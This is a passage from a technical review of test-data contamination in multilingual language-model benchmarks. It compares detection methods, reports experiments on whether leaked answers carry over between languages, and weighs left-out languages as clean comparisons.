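The two studies contradict each other partly because they counted different things. The order test pooled the languages and produced one result per model, while STAMP produced a separate result for each of up to 204 languages. A model that had memorised FLORES only in English and French could count as contaminated in the first study and as 1% contaminated in the second. Only Llama 3.1 8B was in both studies. The methods also have opposite biases here, because the consecutive sentences in FLORES make a positive result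 more likely in the order test, while the preference for machine-written text makes a negative result more likely in STAMP.

Testing STAMP on a known case of contamination, such as BLOOMZ on FLORES, would help to settle this, but neither audit included BLOOMZ. If STAMP failed to flag that case, the 1.2% for other models would mean very little.

The quiz's results also depend on the dataset name in the prompt, which the audit happened to reveal. The English items it used from MGSM and AfriMGSM were the same 100 GSM-8K problems, character for character, so only the dataset name differed. One model's result changed by a single point between the two names, but Gemma 3's changed by 23, and the average change was almost 10 points. The gap between PAWS-X (32.6%) and MILU (21.7%) is about as large as that average.

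Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. In the quiz, models picked the original of AfriMGSM items 45.7% of the time in English and 15.3% in the other languages. For PAWS-X, the figures were 47.6% and 30.1%. The English versions have probably leaked more widely, but the gaps may partly reflect GPT-4.1's ability to find synonyms, which is much worse in some languages than in others. Its altered copies differed from the originals by 48% for Global MMLU in English and by only 6% for AfriMGSM in Amharic. When the options are almost identical, a model that has memorised the item can barely do better than guess. The auditors consider eight of the 85 question sets too weak to support any conclusion. In others, misspellings or changes of meaning could make the altered copies too easy to reject.

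STAMP has the same difficulty because its paraphrases in a low-resource language may be clumsy or inaccurate, which would add noise to the comparison. Its watermark also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and models split these languages less consistently.

Anyone who wants to use a left-out language such as Amharic as a clean comparison can't rely on a 20% quiz score to confirm that nothing leaked, because a contaminated model could score the same as a clean one if the quiz is badly made. An overlap search would also miss translated questions, so none of these tools can establish that a language is clean.

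These methods also don't measure how many points a leak adds to a score. The order test gives only a yes or no, and the auditors stress that the quiz measures recognition, not the share of a test that leaked. Subtracting a German score from a Spanish one does estimate the effect in points of accuracy, though the estimate is uncertain.

Better disclosure would make both approaches easier. The auditors examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 87% gave no contamination analysis. The three that did were Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, which all have downloadable weights, and their analyses used techniques designed for English tests. Of the 15 open releases, 60% disclosed which languages were in the training data, but none of the eight closed releases did. An outsider who doesn't know which languages a model was trained on can't choose a language that was left out, so for those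 eight models the left-out-language check is no more practical than an overlap search.

### Writing new tests

A test written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into it. If the questions were also written originally in the language being tested, there is no English version that could have leaked either. Tests like this are in the minority. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, 56% of the combinations of dataset and language in its survey are translations from English and 36% are native. For the languages with the least data, the native share is about 20%. Developers rarely use the native tests that exist. For example, MILU and AfroBench, a collection of African tests, are almost absent from the 23 releases.

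MILU and INCLUDE, which are native, have low contamination rates, which seems to support this approach, but Global MMLU is mostly translated and its rate is about as low. All three came out in November or December 2024, and four of the seven models were released before 2025, probably too early to have trained on them. Being new may matter more than being native, and that advantage fades as a benchmark ages. Native questions also aren't always new. MILU and INCLUDE draw on real examinations, some of which were probably online before the benchmarks were made.

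A native test also measures something different from a translated one. Idahl and colleagues trained models on either native Norwegian text or text translated from English. The models trained on native text did better on idioms and on a quiz about Norway, while those trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of two American reasoning tests. So if a model does well on XNLI in some language but badly on a native test, the gap may reflect a lack of local knowledge rather than contamination.

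A test takes longer to leak if its owners keep it private, run the models themselves and publish only the scores. But Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, object that nobody else can then check the questions or repeat the evaluation. This is a loss in a small language, because speakers outside the project are the most likely to notice a bad question. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that a financial test reached OpenAI this way.

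Other groups replace their test questions regularly. Musawi and Lu point out that this takes a lot of work, that new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, and that developers may keep training a model after its stated cutoff. They propose tests that a program can generate without limit, such as shifting each letter of a text along the alphabet by a given number of places, so that memorising old items is of little use. But a program can't generate new XNLI or PAWS-X questions by a simple rule, so this approach works only for a narrow range of skills.

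An easier precaution is to write one set of questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the two halves, as Ogunade did with AfriXNLI's splits, but without assuming that the model trained on only one of them. The test must be fairly large, though. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 70%, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so contamination that raised scores by three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

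## Whether leaked answers carry over to other languages

BLOOMZ's score on German PAWS-X is uncontaminated only if the Spanish answers in its tuning data don't help it in German. Critics of testing in left-out languages challenge this condition first, because several teams have trained a model on a translated test and seen its score on the original rise. Most of these experiments leaked the test in another language and tested the model in English. Testing in left-out languages depends on what happens in the reverse case, where the leak is in English or Spanish and the test is in a language the model barely knows.

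Expressing carry-over as a share makes the experiments easier to compare. If training on the English test raises a model's English score by 34 points, and training on the Spanish version raises the same score by 17, the carry-over is 50%.

### Leaks from other languages into English

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, deliberately contaminated two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B. They used three English multiple-choice tests: MMLU (about 14,000 exam questions), ARC-Challenge (science questions that take some reasoning) and MathQA. They used Llama 3 to translate each test into seven languages. They then continued a model's pretraining on one test in one language, repeating it 36 times, and tested the model on the original English questions with no examples in the prompt. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

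| Language of the leaked test | Llama: MMLU | Llama: ARC | Llama: MathQA | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: ARC | Qwen: MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 39.0 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 | 77.5 | 63.7 | 89.5 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 79.9 | 93.1 | 75.0 | 61.8 | 88.1 |
| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 | 76.1 | 69.4 | 90.4 |
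| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 89.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 | 62.0 | 52.6 | 77.2 |

On MMLU, Llama's carry-over was 49% from Spanish and only 4% from German. The same German leak raised Qwen's score by 13 points, so German itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Leaks in European languages generally carried over better than leaks in Asian ones, which Yao and colleagues attribute to shared pieces of words or perhaps to more similar concepts. How well the model knows the language may matter too. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, and leaking the Chinese version of ARC raised its score by 20 points while lowering Llama's by almost five. But on MMLU and MathQA, even Qwen gained less from Chinese than from any of the European languages.

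MathQA had by far the highest carry-over, at 95% from French and 71% from Korean for Llama. Most of its options are numbers, and the numbers in a question normally stay the same in translation, so a model could match a question to its answer without connecting the two languages. Models can't do this on XNLI and XCOPA, so the MathQA results are a poor basis for predicting carry-over on those datasets.

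Some scores fell, including Llama's on ARC, which dropped from 60.8% to 46.2% after training on the Korean version. Leaked answers can't explain a drop. Training on a rough translation 36 times probably damaged the model. If so, each figure in the table is the effect of the leak minus some damage, and the small gains may understate the carry-over. The gains could also overstate it, because Yao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same number of fresh translated questions, so part of each gain could come from practice on the task.

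In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on English training data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions in Arabic. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy on English MMLU rose for every model.

| Model | No leak | 10% of the test | 50% | 100% |
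|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |

Memorised answers can't account for all of this. If a tenth of the test leaks to a model that already answers 33.2% correctly, perfect recall adds at most 0.1 × 66.8, or 6.7 points. Llama gained 4.9, so recall alone would mean it remembered nearly three-quarters of the leaked answers it would otherwise have got wrong. With the whole test leaked, it gained 9.9 of a possible 66.8 points, or 15%. It is hard to see why recall would be so much better with the smaller leak, so most of the 4.9-point gain more likely came from practice at answering exam questions. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the models with more Arabic data also had more training in total, and say a better design would hold the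 total fixed. Mistral's results are easier to explain by recall, since it gained almost nothing from the small leak and 11.3 points from the full one.

Results on XQuAD were mixed. Three models improved, but Mistral's score rose from 30.2 with no leak to 45.5 with a tenth of the test set leaked, then fell to 11.4 with all of it leaked. XQuAD provides the passage at test time, so a model has less need for a memorised answer. An answer learned in Arabic also doesn't match a reference answer written in English.

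### What the detectors missed

Text-matching methods search for the test's English wording, which will not be in the training data if only a Spanish translation leaked. Yao and colleagues ran three detectors on their contaminated models. The question-order test flagged one of the 42 models with a translated leak, fewer than the roughly two false alarms expected by chance. It also missed four of the six English leaks. Asking a model to fill in a hidden answer option worked no better, because success rates were too low to distinguish clean models from contaminated ones.

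The remaining detector measures how often a model correctly continues the test's text. It easily detected the English leak, after which Llama's rate on MMLU was 73%, compared with 10% for the clean model. After the translated leaks, the rate was between 2% and 5%, so by this measure the models trained on the translated test looked less contaminated than the clean model.

Yao and colleagues therefore devised a test that replaces each question's wrong options with right answers to other questions and shuffles the order. For a question about which planet is closest to the Sun, the options might become Mercury, 1789, photosynthesis and the Treaty of Versailles. Anyone who understands the question will find this version easier, but a model that has only learned which options count as correct will recognise all four options as correct.

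The clean Llama's MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 90.1% on the altered version. After the Spanish leak, the model's score fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, and after the French leak, from 79.2% to 36.5%. The German leak had raised the ordinary score by less than two points, yet the model scored only 29.5% on the altered version, where guessing would get 25%. The altered test evidently detects something about the training, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how far the ordinary score is inflated.

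The one exception was Llama contaminated with the German version of ARC, which gained 13.8 points on the altered test, slightly more than the clean model. But the leak had raised its ordinary score by only 0.3 points, so there was little inflation to detect. MathQA was harder to judge because a contaminated model that already scores 95% can't gain the 13.6 points that the clean Llama gained.

The method is also unreliable for models that score near chance. Yao and colleagues applied it to public models and flagged Phi-2 on MMLU because its score rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%, but both scores are at the level of guessing. A model that can't do the ordinary test in that format won't benefit from an easier one, whether or not it is contaminated.

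Abbas and colleagues propose asking the same question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model picks the same option in all three. Agreement rose after the leak in every model, reaching 85% in Gemma. But Gemma answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so most of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. A model that always chose option B would score 100% agreement. Abbas and colleagues call the measure a diagnostic and don't claim it proves contamination, which seems right.

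Evaluators could in principle run the altered-options test in Thai or Quechua, since XCOPA has correct answers to other questions in both languages. This would directly check whether a leak had reached the language used as a clean comparison. The test wouldn't work for XNLI or PAWS-X, because every question has the same few labels.

### Recognising a question and writing the answer

To use a leaked answer, a model has to recognise the question and then produce the answer. These steps are hard to tell apart in multiple-choice tests. In translation, the question is in one language and the answer in another, so researchers can vary each language separately. Tan and colleagues did this with BLOOMZ, whose tuning data included FLORES.

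The study first confirmed that BLOOMZ had memorised the FLORES sentences. BLOOMZ scored 87.6 BLEU when translating them from English into Tamil, but 0.1 and 0.8 on two other collections of Indian-language translations. It scored 75.4 on FLORES in Malayalam and 69.2 in Odia, but never above 2 on the other texts, so memorisation accounted for nearly all of the FLORES score in all three languages.

They then tested every pairing of 15 languages on 997 sentences. Two of the languages, Ewe and Maori, were not in BLOOMZ's training data. BLOOMZ scored about zero when translating into either of them, but above 10 BLEU when translating from them into some of the languages whose translations it had memorised, which was better than the uncontaminated Llama. BLOOMZ could hardly have understood the Ewe, but something in the sentence was enough to bring up the memorised translation.

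Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu are perhaps more informative, because BLOOMZ did train on them. It still scored about zero when translating into them, but got middling scores when translating from them. So the model could use a question in a language it knew poorly, but couldn't write an answer in one.

This weakens the German PAWS-X check. The answer to a PAWS-X item is "Yes" or "No" whatever the language of the sentences, and BLOOMZ can write both words. A label test in an unseen language is therefore like translating from Ewe into Tamil, where the leak still helped, rather than translating into Ewe.

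Tan and colleagues tested how much a source sentence can change before BLOOMZ stops recalling its leaked translation. They used Llama to produce new versions of the source sentences by translating them from a third language, then had BLOOMZ translate these into Tamil. BLOOMZ still scored above 60 BLEU when the new versions were fairly accurate. In a few cases, it scored between 20 and 60 even though the new version shared almost no wording with the original. When Llama translated from Bambara, which it could barely translate, its versions were mostly unrelated to the original and BLOOMZ recalled very little.

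Overlap in wording didn't predict recall well. In Vietnamese, Llama's paraphrases were much closer to the original sentences than its translations from Portuguese were (62.6 BLEU against 30.8), but BLOOMZ did worse with the paraphrases (62.2 against 79.4).

Garbled sentences often kept their names and numbers, so Tan and colleagues tried replacing these. Changing one per sentence lowered BLOOMZ's scores by 5 to 10 BLEU, and changing all of them lowered the scores by 10 to 20. They suggest this as a test for memorisation. However, they scored the output against the original translations, which contain the old names and numbers, so even a perfect translator would lose points. Llama lost about 5 points when one was changed and about 10 when all were. Subtracting Llama's losses leaves a drop of at most about 10 points for BLOOMZ, so names and numbers are part of what triggers the memorised translations,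 but probably not most of it.

*Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that fixed the scoring, moved 200 FLORES sentences to new settings, with local names and places, and provided a matching English translation for each. Of 32 open models translating into English, most scored within about two BLEU of their result on the original sentences, but Aya Expanse 8B fell by 8.9 and Seed-X-PPO-7B by 9.7, with large drops from most source languages. Memorizing the English sentences would produce this pattern, because they are the same for every source language. But neither model put the old names into its translations much more often than the others did, and models built for translation tended to lose points on local content anyway. Chen and colleagues treat the drops as a hint of overfitting to FLORES, and the evidence supports little more than that.

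Tan and colleagues also deliberately contaminated Llama by fine-tuning it on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages. They then tested it on pairs it had not trained on, such as French to German. BLEU rose in most of these pairs, by up to 16 points, but COMET, a score based on similarity of meaning, fell in nearly all of them. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was reproducing some sentences word for word and translating the rest worse than before. The experiment shows that a leak can carry over to new pairings of languages, but every language tested was in the fine-tuning data.

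### Leaks in a language the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning a model until it recites a test may exaggerate what happens when a few copies turn up in pretraining. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* reports an experiment in which a team at Google tested this. The team first removed test sentences that already had copies in the data, then pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They added sentences from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, to branches of the same training run, varying the number of copies (1, 10 or 100), the timing, and whether the model saw the source sentence, its translation or both.

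Leaking the source sentences with their translations raised scores by up to 9 BLEU in the smaller model and up to 30 in the larger one, which has 8 billion parameters. On average, the effect was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. The gains were up to 26 points bigger than those on the 2024 competition's sentences, which hadn't leaked, so most of the improvement was score inflation. Leaking only the sources or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

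The weak effect of translations alone seems to contradict the BLOOMZ result, where memory of the target sentence accounted for most of the effect. The results may differ because BLOOMZ learned each Tamil sentence as the answer to a prompt, while a Tamil sentence on its own has no link to the question it should answer. Once the model has learned to link the English or French version of a sentence to the Tamil one, the Ewe version may be close enough to trigger the same answer.

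The timing of a leak also mattered. An early leak raised the 8-billion-parameter model's German-to-English translation score by around 70 BLEU, and about 40 points of that gain remained after another 100,000 training steps. Instruction tuning comes near the end of training, so its leaks have less time to fade.

In the same experiment, leaks in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba produced no inflation. With 100 copies of each item, the larger model's score for translating each language into English changed by less than one BLEU point. Even immediately after the leak, the scores had risen by only one to three points. The team concluded that, at least at these model sizes, leaked items have a measurable effect only if the model already knows some of the language.

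This result is somewhat reassuring for supporters of testing in unseen languages, but it doesn't show whether leaked answers carry over from one language to another. It suggests that an evaluator using Wolof needn't worry much if a few Wolof test items slipped into pretraining. A model that had memorised the answers in English might still be able to use them in Wolof. The experiment didn't test this, because the model saw the questions only in the language of the test.

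Inflation doesn't always increase with a model's knowledge of a language. In the main experiment, leaks raised scores more for translation out of English than into it, even though the models were worse at translating out of English to begin with. Inflation may be greatest in languages that a model knows moderately well, where it can use a leaked answer but still has many mistakes to correct. Evaluators would also find those languages the most convenient for the check. The Google team ran each condition only once, so small differences between languages are weak evidence.

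### From English into other languages

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* calls the path from an English leak to higher scores on translated tests "poorly characterized". It also cites the 2024 experiment with Llama and Qwen as evidence that English leaks inflate scores in other languages, although that experiment's main results concerned transfer from other languages into English.

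Yao and colleagues made one comparison in the direction that the check relies on. They scored their MMLU-contaminated Llama models on the test's different language versions. The model with the English leak answered 98% of the English questions correctly, but averaged 52% across the versions. Only one of the eight leaks they compared produced a lower average, and the French leak produced the highest.

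If English answers carried over completely, that average would have been close to 98%. The lower score is the best direct evidence that they don't carry over completely, and it comes from languages with plenty of training data. It doesn't show what share of the answers carried over, because 36 passes over English text may also have made the model worse in other languages, offsetting some of the leak's help. The questions were also machine-translated, so some may have been hard to answer regardless.

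Ogunade's audit of AfriXNLI gives a rough upper limit on carry-over to much less familiar languages. In the 15 African languages outside XNLI, XLM-R-large scored about 19 points above guessing, whereas perfect recall would have added 66.7. Carry-over was therefore at most 28%, and less if the model had any real ability in those languages. The estimate assumes that the model trained on the English test items, which Ogunade inferred but could not confirm.

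The most extensive evidence in this direction comes from novels. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) took passages from 20 English books that likely appear many times in models' training data. They used existing translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and machine-translated the passages into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy, for which they found no published translations. Models had to name the book and its author, or fill in a character's name that had been removed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

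| Task | English | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o names book and author | 92.3 | 83.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o fills in the missing name | 38.6 | 19.7 | 6.3 |
| Average model names book and author | 63.8 | 47.2 | 36.5 |
| The same, with the character's name hidden | 33.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

GPT-4o evidently recognised most of the books in translations that could not have been in its training data. The models scored close to zero on passages from books published in 2024, so they weren't just making lucky guesses. GPT-4o was much worse at recalling details, and correctly filled in names about a sixth as often in the new translations as in English.

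The last row explains much of the gap. With the character's name removed, the average model identified only 6.7% of the newly translated passages, but shuffling a passage's words lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 points. The models apparently relied on names and a few other words, with little need to follow the sentences. Someone who had never read *Alice in Wonderland* could likewise identify a page that mentioned Alice.

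Recognising a name may not be enough to recall a benchmark answer. XNLI pairs each first sentence with three second sentences, one for each label, so a model that recognises the first sentence from a name still has to work out which second sentence follows it. Benchmark questions also appear far less often in training data than famous novels do. For both reasons, the 69.4% figure probably overstates the risk to a test like XNLI, and 6.3% may be closer to the actual risk.

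Most of these models had already seen the six languages in training, and only the translations were new. OLMo comes closest to a test on unseen languages, because its developers reportedly trained it only on English. It still named the book and author more than 22% of the time in every language except Maithili, which is not written in the Latin alphabet. English training data usually contains some text in other languages, and names look much the same in any language that uses the Latin alphabet.

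### Clean scores and scores near the floor

These results suggest that a leak helps only if the model has some competence in the languages involved, but recognising a leaked question can take much less competence than answering it without the leak. This makes it hard to choose a language for the check. Leaked answers may carry over into a language the model handles well, but in one it can't handle, its score may be too close to zero or chance to be useful.

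A simple calculation shows what a usable middle ground would require. Suppose a model has memorised, in English, a random fifth of a test made up of two-option questions. In the new language, it understands some share of the questions, gets 80% of those right and guesses on the rest. The table compares two assumptions about which leaked questions the model recognises; the figures are illustrative.

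| Questions understood | Score without the leak | Points added if it recognises only what it understands | Points added if it recognises every leaked question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 65% | 2 | 7 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 1 | 8.5 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 10 |

If recognition of leaked items and understanding decline together in a less familiar language, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the score's margin above guessing. For example, the leak might add 4 points to a score that is 30 points above guessing in one language, and 1 point to a score that is 7.5 points above it in a less familiar one. The inflation is about 13% of the margin in both cases, so testing in the less familiar language doesn't make the measurement proportionally cleaner.

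If the model recognises leaked questions by their names and numbers, the leak distorts scores more as the model's understanding declines. At 25% understanding, the leak would add more points than the model's real ability does. BLOOMZ's translation from Ewe looks like a mild case of this.

The check works well only if recognition disappears before understanding does. GPT-4o's poor recall of names in new translations suggests that this can happen, at least for details. The model with the English MMLU leak also suggests this, since its near-perfect recall in English clearly didn't carry over to the other languages. So the dilemma doesn't prove that the check must fail.

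The type of test also affects how serious the floor is. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from a BLEU score of 1.5. A multiple-choice score of 57.5% on 500 questions is more than three standard errors above guessing, so the evaluator can at least tell that the model has some ability. But two models with scores of 57% and 60% would be hard to rank, and the evaluator could not detect inflation of a single point.

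A model that can read Yoruba reasonably well will score above the floor on a Yoruba test, but it will also be better able to match a question to one it memorised in English. Results from 2022 models with little Yoruba in their training data may therefore be weak evidence of whether Yoruba is a safe choice for testing current models.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure both a model's ability in each language and how much leaked answers inflate its score. Researchers would split a parallel test in half at random, train a model on one half in English with the answers, and score it on both halves in languages ranging from German to Wolof. The score on the half that didn't leak would show the model's ability, and the difference between the halves would show the inflation. Any languages where the difference was close to zero and the score on the clean half was well above guessing would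 be the ones to use. None of the studies here ran this experiment, although Ogunade's development and test splits would allow something close to it for mDeBERTa in Yoruba and Zulu.

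## What a lower score in an unseen language shows

Even if leaked Spanish answers don't help a model in German, an inflated Spanish score could explain most of a 20-point drop between the two languages, or none of it. Researchers could find out how misleading these drops are by measuring them on tests that didn't leak.

BLOOMZ's tuning data contained no known questions from XCOPA, XStoryCloze, XNLI or XWinograd. Some questions may have leaked into its pretraining data, but otherwise any gap between languages on these tests should reflect a difference in ability.

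### Drops of up to 20 points without a known leak

Muennighoff and colleagues, who made BLOOMZ and mT0, averaged BLOOMZ's accuracy separately over the languages in its training data and the languages left out of it. They did the same for the 13-billion-parameter version of mT0. Its tuning data also lacked the left-out languages, but its pretraining data included them. The table gives accuracy in per cent with English instructions, first for the languages in BLOOMZ's training data and then, after the arrow, for the left-out languages.

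| Test | Guessing | BLOOMZ | Drop | mT0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 50 | 72.5 → 54.3 | 18.2 | 81.4 → 72.7 | 8.7 |
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 81.7 → 61.6 | 20.1 | 82.0 → 79.3 | 2.7 |
| XNLI | 33 | 53.0 → 45.7 | 7.3 | 48.2 → 48.5 | −0.3 |
| XWinograd | 50 | 60.1 → 56.0 | 4.1 | 70.5 → 70.8 | −0.3 |

BLOOMZ scored 20 points lower on XStoryCloze and 18 points lower on XCOPA in unseen languages. The much smaller drops for mT0 suggest that BLOOMZ's pretraining, rather than contamination, was the main cause. On three of the four tests, mT0 lost less than three points in languages that were missing only from its tuning.

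BLOOMZ, with 176 billion parameters, is also larger than mT0, has a different architecture and builds on a model pretrained on far less text. But both models answered the same questions in the same languages, so hard questions or poor translations can't easily explain why BLOOMZ's score fell so much more.

The averages also cover different languages on each test:

| Test | In BLOOMZ's training data | Left out |
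|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Chinese, Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Vietnamese | Estonian, Haitian Creole, Italian, Quechua, Thai, Turkish |
| XStoryCloze | Arabic, Basque, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu | Burmese, Russian |
| XNLI | Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Spanish, Swahili, Urdu, Vietnamese | Bulgarian, German, Greek, Russian, Thai, Turkish |
| XWinograd | Chinese, French, Portuguese | Japanese, Russian |

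(The XNLI and XWinograd averages for the first group may also include English.)

The XStoryCloze drop therefore rests on only two left-out languages, and BLOOMZ's results in them are very different. Its model card on Hugging Face lists 81.7% for Russian and 52.4%, barely better than guessing, for Burmese. These figures are higher than the averages above because they come from the best prompt for each language, according to a note on another BLOOMZ card, while Muennighoff and colleagues used the median of five prompts.

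On the same card, BLOOMZ scores 94.4% in Spanish, 81.2% in Telugu and 79.8% in Swahili, a spread of nearly 15 points among languages it trained on. An evaluator could therefore find a gap of 42 points by comparing Spanish with Burmese, or no gap by comparing Telugu with Russian.

The groups also overlap somewhat on XNLI, where German (54.4%) and Russian (54.0%) score higher than Swahili (52.1%) and Urdu (50.8%). On XCOPA, BLOOMZ gets 74% in Italian and 51% in Estonian, though the model card's XCOPA scores come from only 100 questions per language. Italian made up an estimated 0.28% of BLOOM's pretraining text and Estonian 0.06%. Italian is also close to Spanish and French, and BLOOM's training data included much more of both. The amount of stray text can't fully explain the scores, since German had about seven times as large a share as Russian and scored about the same.

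The mT0 average for XCOPA also includes an outlier, Quechua. It is doubtful that mT0's pretraining data included Quechua, although Muennighoff and colleagues say it included all the left-out languages. Aya, which is also built on mT5, scores 56% in Quechua and between 79% and 88% in the other ten languages. If mT0 got about 55% in Quechua, its average in the other five left-out languages would be 76%, and excluding Quechua would shrink its XCOPA drop from 8.7 points to about 5.

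Tuning on a language can also improve a model's scores in that language without leaked questions. Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, trained 52 versions of a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM on Bactrian-X's general instructions, adding one language at a time. XCOPA accuracy in Estonian, Italian and Thai generally improved once the language was added, though Turkish stayed about the same. In Quechua, which was in neither the pretraining nor the tuning data, accuracy fluctuated around the untuned model's however many other languages were added. So some of the gap between a tuned language and a left-out one comes from the tuning itself and would remain on new questions.

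### Subtracting a comparison model's drop

An evaluator can try to control for the difference in ability between languages by testing a second model that has similar language skills but didn't train on the test.

| | Spanish | German | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 88 | 70 | 18 |
| Clean comparison model | 78 | 68 | 10 |

The clean model's 10-point drop from Spanish to German is an estimate of how far a score falls because a model is weaker in German. The suspect model drops by 18 points, so the leak inflated its Spanish score by an estimated 18 − 10 = 8 points. Without the leak, its Spanish score would be about 80%.

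This works only if both models would lose the same number of points without a leak. If the suspect model's German is so much weaker that it would have lost 15 points anyway, its inflation is 3 points, and the estimate of 8 is far too high. The estimate can just as easily be too low. If 5 of the comparison model's 78 points in Spanish come from an undetected leak, its drop would have been 5 points without that leak, and the suspect model's inflation is 13. Carry-over also lowers the estimate. If leaked answers added 6 points to the suspect model's German score, the real inflation in Spanish is 14 points, not 8.

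The calculation uses four scores, each with its own sampling error. With 2,000 questions per language, as in PAWS-X, the estimate of 8 points has a standard error of about 1.9. With 500 questions, as in XCOPA, the standard error is about 3.8, so the 95% interval runs from under 1 point to over 15. The error may be somewhat smaller in practice because the models answer the same questions in both languages.

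The method can produce large errors when the two models are poorly matched, as BLOOMZ and mT0 are. Neither model's tuning data included the four tests above, so using mT0 as the comparison model for BLOOMZ should give an estimate near zero. Instead, the estimate is about 17 points on XStoryCloze, 10 on XCOPA, 8 on XNLI and 4 on XWinograd. On XStoryCloze, the subtraction removes less than 3 of the 20 points it should have.

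A better comparison model would share the suspect model's pretraining and therefore its way of splitting text into tokens, which can affect some languages more than others. Muennighoff and colleagues released such a model for BLOOMZ, called BLOOMZ-P3, which is BLOOM tuned only on P3's English tasks. An evaluator could compare the two on PAWS-X in Spanish and German. BLOOMZ-P3 isn't entirely clean, since P3 includes PAWS, the English test behind PAWS-X. It also wasn't tuned on Spanish paraphrase questions, so the difference in Spanish scores would combine any inflation with the ordinary benefit of that tuning.

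Even a well-matched model can be a poor control if something odd happened in its training. When Ji and Chen added Korean to their tuning mixture, average accuracy fell noticeably on all three tests. They checked the training curves and found nothing wrong. An evaluator who used that version as the comparison model would have got misleading results, which is a good reason to use more than one comparison model.

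### Scores near the floor

BLOOMZ dropped 4 points on XWinograd and 18 on XCOPA, but it started only 10 points above guessing on XWinograd. It lost 41% of its margin above guessing on XWinograd, 37% on XNLI, 63% on XStoryCloze and 81% on XCOPA. A weak model has few points to lose, so subtracting its drop from a strong model's will leave part of the strong model's difference in ability in the estimate. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the shares as well as the points.

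Random guessing may also be the wrong baseline. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) found that, with their prompts, BLOOMZ and Aya failed to predict XNLI's "neutral" label. They therefore merged "neutral" with "contradiction" and asked only whether the first sentence implies the second. BLOOMZ scored 65% to 69% in the left-out languages they tested and 70% to 74% in the languages it had trained on.

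XNLI has equal numbers of its three labels, so a model that always answered "no" would get 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Measured against 67%, these scores show that BLOOMZ had almost no ability in the left-out languages and not much in the others.

A model can also score well above any such floor with little training in the test language. Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples and tested it on machine translations into languages outside the roughly 100 in its pretraining data. It averaged 18 points above guessing on XNLI and 29 points above guessing on PAWS-X (about 79% accuracy). Some of these languages are probably close to ones in that data.

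Choenni and colleagues also built a much simpler XNLI classifier from lists of word meanings aligned across languages. They trained it only on English examples, and it scored 73% in German and 69% in Greek. It scored higher in French (79%) than in English (75%), which is odd enough to warrant caution about the exact figures. The word lists did give the classifier some information about each language. Still, the results suggest that a model can answer XNLI fairly well from the meanings of words, without the broader competence that a good score might seem to show. If so, a model may lose little accuracy in a language it knows poorly, and the drop will understate how much weaker its skills in that language are.

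### The language of the instructions

With English instructions, BLOOMZ scored 7.3 points lower on XNLI in the left-out languages than in the languages it had trained on. Muennighoff and colleagues also machine-translated the instructions into each test language. BLOOMZ then scored 37.6% in the languages it had trained on and 36.5% in the left-out ones, a drop of 1.1 points. The drop shrank because both scores had fallen close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the model's knowledge of the languages had not changed.

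Using English instructions for the tuned languages and translated instructions for the left-out languages would have produced a drop of 16.5 points. But the effect depends on the test, and on XCOPA, translating all the instructions changed BLOOMZ's drop by less than two points.

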